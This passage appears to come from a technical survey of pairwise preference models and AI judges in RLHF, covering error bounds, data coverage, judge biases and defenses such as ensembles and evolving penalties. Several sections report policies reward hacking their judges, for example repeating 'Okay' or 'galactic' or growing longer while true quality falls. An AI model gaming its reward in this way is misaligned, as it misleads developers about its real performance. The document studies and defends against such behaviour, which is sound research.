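Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give a statistical reason why preference models may be easier to exploit. They consider K responses to one prompt and assume that each response i has a true scalar score r_i between −1/4 and 1/4, and that response i beats response j with probability 1/2 + r_i − r_j. This simplifies the algebra by replacing the sigmoid of the Bradley–Terry model with a linear function. Raters label every pair n times.

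An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair's probability from that pair's n labels alone. A scalar model averages a response's results against all the others, so n(K − 1) labels contribute to each score. With M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs, Formenti and colleagues derive an upper bound on the largest error for any pair. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

- preference model: √(log(2M/δ) / (2n))
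- scalar model: √(2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²)).

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. The table gives both for 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05.

| Responses (K) | Bound for the preference model | Bound for the scalar model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.015 | 20 |

In this toy case the actual errors differ too, which the gap between the two upper bounds doesn't prove by itself. If all pairs are close to even, a pairwise estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of 0.05. The scalar estimate's standard error is smaller by a factor of √(K/2), which makes it 0.022 for ten responses.

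The argument applies less clearly to real judges. The unrestricted model is a table with a separate entry for each pair, while a neural network shares its parameters across pairs, so a label on one pair also changes its estimates for similar pairs. The General Preference Model gives each response one embedding, which has several numbers where a scalar model has one, so it pools comparisons much as a scalar model does. Formenti and colleagues use judges of this kind in their experiments, so the factor of √K doesn't describe those judges.

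The toy case also favors the scalar model because it assumes that scalar scores can represent the true preferences. In the earlier three-person cycle, the scalar estimate for every pair approaches 1/2 instead of 2/3, so an error of 1/6 remains however many labels the developer collects. The bound on the pairwise preference model's error falls below 1/6 at 87 labels per pair. A scalar model is therefore safer when labels are few and preferences are nearly transitive, and a pairwise model is safer when labels are plentiful and real cycles are large.

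### Comparisons against every opponent

More labels reduce the error on pairs in the data, but an opponent may produce responses that the data lack. Suppose a dataset compares only A and B, which tie. A third response, C, never appears, and its true win probabilities could follow either of two patterns:

| Comparison | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A beats C | 0.6 | 0.1 |
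| B beats C | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The equilibrium policy always produces A in case 1 and B in case 2. Half the responses in the dataset are therefore equilibrium responses in either case, but the comparisons look the same in both. A policy that always produces A loses to C 90% of the time in case 2. A policy that mixes A and B equally loses to C 65% of the time in both cases. No policy is safe in both cases, and collecting more comparisons of A and B doesn't help.

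*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* constructs two preference problems in which the data policy produces every equilibrium response at least half as often as the equilibrium policy does. It proves that, for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the strongest opponent beats the resulting policy at least about 53% of the time on average in at least one of the two problems.

With scalar rewards, A's score doesn't depend on C, so an algorithm that avoids unfamiliar responses can do nearly as well as the best policy that the data represent well. The chi-squared penalty described earlier provides a guarantee of this sort. In a game, A's value depends on how it does against C, so avoiding C doesn't remove the uncertainty about A.

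Researchers have proposed several conditions under which the data are sufficient. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes unilateral coverage, in which the data represent the equilibrium and every way one player could depart from it. The paper calls this condition necessary and sufficient for a meaningful guarantee, citing earlier work on multi-step games. The self-play algorithm in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* requires less coverage. For any policy, the data must represent some reply that is nearly as strong as the best one, but not every reply. Unilateral coverage is therefore presumably necessary only in the worst case.

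Even the weaker condition is hard to meet with a language model, because the strongest reply to a policy may be a text that nobody has sampled. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) finds the same dependence on the opponent when the objective includes a KL penalty. It concludes that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough and recommends collecting new comparisons during training.

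### How a small average error grows

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) calculates how much damage a judge's errors can do when a program chooses among a fixed model's responses. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs sampled from the reference policy μ. The coverage measure C of a policy π is the average of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over responses from π, so a policy that always produces the same response y has C = 1/μ(y | x).

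An example based on their proof shows how a low average error can be misleading. Suppose μ produces ten responses equally often. The judge gives y₁ a 0.6 probability of beating each of the others and rates all remaining pairs as even. It is right about every pair except y₁ against y₂, where the true probability that y₁ wins is either 0.8 or 0.4. Either way, the judge's root-mean-square error is only 0.028.

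If the true probability that y₁ beats y₂ is 0.8, the best policy always produces y₁. If it is 0.4, y₂ beats y₁, and no response beats y₂ more than half the time. An algorithm with access only to the judge's estimates can't distinguish the two cases, so whatever policy it produces, some opponent will win at least 55% of comparisons against that policy in at least one of them.

In general, the damage grows in proportion to ε · C, where C is the largest value for any policy. Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with a known result for scalar rewards, where the damage grows with ε · √C. In that result, C refers only to the policy one hopes to match. For a policy that always writes a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, √C is 100 and C is 10,000. The two values of ε aren't directly comparable, because one measures errors in scores and the other measures errors in probabilities.

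A language model gives many long responses probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so the largest possible C is too large for the upper bound to guarantee anything. The lower bound is more informative because it applies to every algorithm. No game-solving method can correct an error in the judge that can't be detected from the method's inputs.

Mild optimization can still work well. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared them all using a preference model, and drew the final answer from the equilibrium of the resulting game, a method they call Best-of-Nash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not used in the selection, compared the answers with reference answers on 100 prompts per dataset.

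| Dataset | Win rate of the starting model (%) | Win rate of Best-of-Nash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 68.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 48.8 |

On TLDR, the win rate kept rising up to 64 samples, so exploitation of the judge had not yet outweighed the gains. But the method can only return a response that the starting model wrote within 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning can make much rarer responses common.

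### Searching for a judge's mistakes

Formenti and colleagues trained policies to look for a preference model's mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stood in for human raters as the oracle and labeled 89,625 pairs of UltraFeedback responses. The team used part of this dataset to train five preference models, each on about 10,000 pairs from a separate set of prompts. All five started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

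On 37,614 held-out pairs, each of the five judges agreed with the oracle 74–75% of the time, and their averaged probabilities agreed 75.7% of the time. The variance of their estimates helped to identify errors. The averaged verdict was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the highest.

The search uses the Leader and Follower from Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, but with a different reward. The Follower gets a higher reward when the five judges disagree about the pair, and the Leader gets a higher reward when they agree. Both policies were 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained for 500 steps on 2,000 prompts.

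The researchers then generated 1,600 pairs on new prompts with the trained policies and another 1,600 with the untrained ones. They queried the oracle 11 times about each pair, in random order, and counted a verdict as reversed when the judges' average favored the response that the oracle rejected. They flagged a pair if its disagreement was high enough to rank in the top tenth of the untrained policies' pairs.

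| Share of all pairs | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reversed | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Same, where the oracle chose one side over 80% of the time | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Reversed, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the yield of flagged errors but nearly halved the total number of errors. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to errors that come with high disagreement.

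A developer who can generate text cheaply but must pay for labels would find more errors per label without the game. Among the trained policies' flagged pairs, 29.7% were reversed. Only about a tenth of the untrained policies' pairs were flagged, which implies that roughly 44% of those were reversed. Even an unflagged random pair from the untrained policies was more likely to contain an error than a flagged pair from the trained ones. The trained policies may find different and more useful errors, but the experiment doesn't test that.

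The judges were wrong on 24.3% of held-out pairs from the original dataset but on 34.3% of pairs written by the small, untrained Qwen policy. The two responses in each Qwen pair may have been harder to tell apart, but poor coverage of such text in the judges' training data is another likely cause.

Although the Leader was rewarded for agreement among the judges, in a side experiment it won 54.9% of comparisons against a policy trained by Nash learning and 50.7% against a Stackelberg Leader trained to win comparisons. However, it had 500 update steps and a training limit of 1,500 tokens per response, while the other two policies had 63 steps and a limit of 512 tokens. The oracle that decided these comparisons had also labeled the judges' training data.

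These results identify weak points that a policy trained to win could also find. They don't measure how often an ordinary policy exploits a preference model, because the Follower was rewarded for disagreement rather than for winning.

### Length and style

Length and formatting are the most familiar of these weak points. Liu and colleagues, who trained the pairwise judge RRM, noted that a judge can predict many preference labels from these features alone.

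A moving opponent can make a length bias worse than a fixed baseline does. In self-play, the policy competes against its own current responses, so a judge that favors the longer response rewards further growth in every round. PairRM appears to have done this with the IPO model of Wu and colleagues in 2024. By contrast, comparisons within a group stop rewarding a habit such as opening with a particular word once every response has it, but they don't penalize it either.

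Newer judges that reason before answering can have similar problems even when their verdicts look accurate. Lai and colleagues compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B (a different model from RRM). The table's second column shows how often each judge chose the labeled winner on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. The third shows how often a correct verdict came with an unsound explanation.

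| Judge | Accuracy on the three benchmarks (%) | Correct verdicts with unsound explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1, 87.9, 65.2 | 40.0, 20.1, 36.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7, 88.5, 65.1 | 59.0, 36.7, 62.4 |

They then trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with each judge, and its reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on independent tests of general ability, science, programming and instruction following kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B. The judges' benchmark accuracy did not predict this difference, since they were within a point of each other on all three benchmarks.

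Lai and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to exploit the superficial features that RRM-32B relied on. This fits the results, but two judges are too few to establish the cause, and a written explanation may not reflect what determined the verdict.

A policy trained with scalar reward models can come to repeat one stylistic habit in most of its outputs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on counseling and creative writing. In counseling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward models' scores kept rising, while the score on an outside counseling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 and the score on a writing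 benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

Both reward models were Bradley–Terry models, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about pairwise judges. But pairwise judges are trained on the same kind of labels, and a judge that sees two responses together can still prefer one because it contains a favored word. In a more extreme case, answers with no relevant content have achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks that use a language model as the judge.

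A direct comparison of the two kinds of judge would require training both on the same labels, training a policy against each, and scoring the policies with an independent evaluator. The summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues does part of this, but its results depended so much on the opponent used during training that the effect of the judge is hard to isolate.

### Ensembles, new labels and retraining

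One theoretical defense is to assume the worst about uncertain comparisons. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* scores a policy by its lowest win probability against any opponent under any preference model that fits the data reasonably well. A policy then gains nothing by exploiting one model's mistake if another plausible model corrects it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* considers this kind of method computationally impractical because it has to search over a set of models.

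An ensemble is a more practical approximation, but its members can make the same mistake. In Formenti and colleagues' experiment, 8% of verdicts were wrong even where the five judges agreed most. The judges disagreed more on a wrong verdict than on a right one in 67% of comparisons, only moderately better than chance. Averaging their estimates raised accuracy by half a percentage point over the best single judge. All five started from the same base model and learned from the same oracle, so a more varied ensemble might do better.

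A simpler signal, the average estimate's closeness to 0.5, identified errors slightly better, at 71%. It would make a poor reward for the search, though, because the Follower could earn the maximum by copying the Leader's answer. Every judge gives a pair of identical responses exactly 0.5, so their disagreement about the copy would be zero.

New labels address the coverage problem more directly, since a developer can collect them on the policy's current responses. But the labeling must be repeated, and the labels must reach the judge before the policy's responses have changed. Formenti and colleagues propose sending flagged pairs to human raters and updating the judges, but they leave open whether this would make the judges harder to exploit.

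Retraining the judge on better data has improved the policies trained on its preferences. Liu and colleagues (2024) added off-topic responses to RRM's training data, which makes length and format less useful for predicting the winner because a long, well-formatted answer to the wrong prompt has to lose. The retrained judge was more accurate, and a policy trained with DPO on its preferences had a length-corrected win rate of 52.49% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.46% using the original judge. The policy's MT-Bench score was 8.31 instead of 7.27. The length correction makes it unlikely that longer answers alone explain the higher win rate.

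Lai and colleagues changed the training reward for judges that write explanations. Another model compares the judge's explanation with a reference explanation, and the judge loses credit for a correct verdict if its reason is unsound. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-14B, measured on HelpSteer3.

| Training of the judge | Accuracy (%) | Correct verdicts with unsound explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
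| None | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Reward for the correct verdict | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| Reward for the verdict and the explanation | 76.3 | 29.2 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge more accurate but worsened its explanations. Lai and colleagues report that policies trained with the third judge improved in science, programming, instruction following and general tasks.

Retraining a reward model on known exploits may not stop reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues retrained their scalar reward model on the habits they had discovered, and a policy trained against the new model still hacked it. Updating the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers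 the reward by 0.5.

With these penalties, the policy finished at 3.80 instead of 3.37 on the counseling benchmark and at 60.5 instead of 54.8 on the writing benchmark. In both tasks, the final version beat the best version from training on the reward model alone. A developer could subtract similar penalties from a win probability, but they would need to adjust the weight of 0.5, which is half of that reward's range.
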